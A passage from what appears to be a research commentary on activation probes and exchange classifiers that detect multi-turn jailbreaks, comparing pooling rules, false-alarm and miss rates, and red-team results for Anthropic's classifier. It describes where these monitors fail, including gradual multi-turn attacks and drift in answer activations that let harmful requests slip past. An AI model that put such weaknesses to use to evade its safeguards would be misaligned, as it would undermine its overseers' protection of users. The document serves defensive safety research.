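| MultiMax, trained with attention weights | 2.70% | 70.49% | 16.22% | 24.59% |
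| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.51% | 19.67% | 13.51% | 19.67% |

The mean missed the most attacks, although it should do best when harm is spread evenly. The harm in these attacks evidently isn't spread evenly, because they end in explicitly malicious messages that look harmful by themselves. That also explains why taking a maximum didn't fail. MultiMax trained with the maximum missed fewer attacks than the attention probe, with the same number of false alarms. Conversations that never become explicit would be a harder test for these rules, but the paper has no separate results for them.

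The EMA probe's low miss rate is misleading because the probe flagged 75% of the benign conversations as well as about 95% of the attacks. Its alarms mostly indicate that a conversation is about security. The stricter threshold still left false alarms at 67%. The attention-trained MultiMax probe improved much more, with error rates fairly close to those of Gemini 2.5 Flash under the weight of 1.

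Some of these false alarms probably come from the number of turns. On single harmless security questions, the EMA probe raised false alarms 16.78% of the time. If every turn of a conversation independently had that chance, the chance of at least one false alarm would reach 75% between seven and eight turns. The same calculation for the attention-trained MultiMax probe gives between six and seven turns. The paper doesn't report how many turns the conversations have, but these numbers are plausible.

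A better threshold can't fully solve this problem. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested probes on 70 pairs of requests, each with one harmful and one harmless request about similar material. A harmful request can score above its harmless partner but below the harmless request in another pair. Any threshold low enough to catch the harmful request also flags that other pair's harmless one. Such cases are common in security work, because researchers inspect harmful instructions to test or train safeguards.

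### How certain are these differences?

The paper lists 320 multi-turn test conversations, and every error rate in the table fits a split of 259 attacks and 61 benign conversations. If that split is right, mean pooling raised 5 false alarms, attention 2 and rolling attention 7. With only 61 benign conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate is roughly 0.4% to 11% for the attention probe and 5% to 22% for rolling attention, too wide to tell which has the lower rate. The EMA probe's 46 false alarms are far too many to be chance.

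The evidence on miss rates is stronger. Of the 259 synthetic attack conversations, attention missed 93 and rolling attention missed 68, a larger difference than random variation in the test sample would usually produce. But each result comes from one selected copy of the probe, and the conversations may be similar enough to provide less information than 259 independent attacks would.

Training data may matter as much as pooling here. Only 41 of the 3,175 training examples (about 1.3%) were multi-turn attacks. Another table in the paper indicates that training also included benign multi-turn conversations, but the list of training data has no entry for them. According to the dataset description, Kramár and colleagues made these conversations by joining single-turn ones, so a probe can learn little from them about how a harmless discussion develops. A probe trained on more realistic examples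 might learn to use the history in the activations, and the ranking of the pooling rules could change.

### Why read the answer together with the input?

A useful answer often has to bring together information scattered across the input, so it can contain a harmful passage even if no passage in the input was harmful. The answer can also look harmless to a monitor that hasn't seen the question. Anthropic's exchange classifier addresses both problems by checking the input first, then checking the answer together with the input as the model writes it.

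Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared this with their previous system, in which one classifier read the input and another read only the output. They set both systems to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat and asked people to break them:

| | Separate input and output classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
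| Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | 0.01871 | 0.00885 |
| Attacks that answered all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Time to find such an attack | 27 hours on average | 100 hours |

The rate of high-risk vulnerabilities fell by about half when the researchers applied their existing input classifier to whole exchanges, without special training or new data.

The counts are small, however. If both systems were equally vulnerable, the exchange classifier would still account for two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. The systems also differ in more than the text the classifier reads. The exchange classifier uses Claude Haiku 3.5 to check answers, whereas the older system used a smaller, cheaper model. They also protected different Claude models, though the researchers doubt this made much difference. The result supports reading both sides together, but it doesn't show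 how much of the improvement comes from the added context rather than the larger classifier.

A probe could get the same context without the extra computation by scoring the answer's tokens, whose activations already depend on the input. The probes in the Google DeepMind tests don't score those tokens. If the answer gathers the harmful content into one passage, even a maximum or a short window might work on requests spread across the input.

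One earlier finding suggests that answer tokens can be misleading too. According to Husieva and Alvarez, a 2025 study by Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the activations of a model's own answers moved towards those of harmless answers as an attack went on over more turns. A probe trained only on single-turn exchanges might therefore miss a harmful answer late in a conversation. The study used five hand-written attacks on one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Anthropic trains its probe on whole exchanges, but it is unclear whether the probe has the same weakness, because Cunningham, Wei and colleagues give one attack success rate across all their test exchanges.
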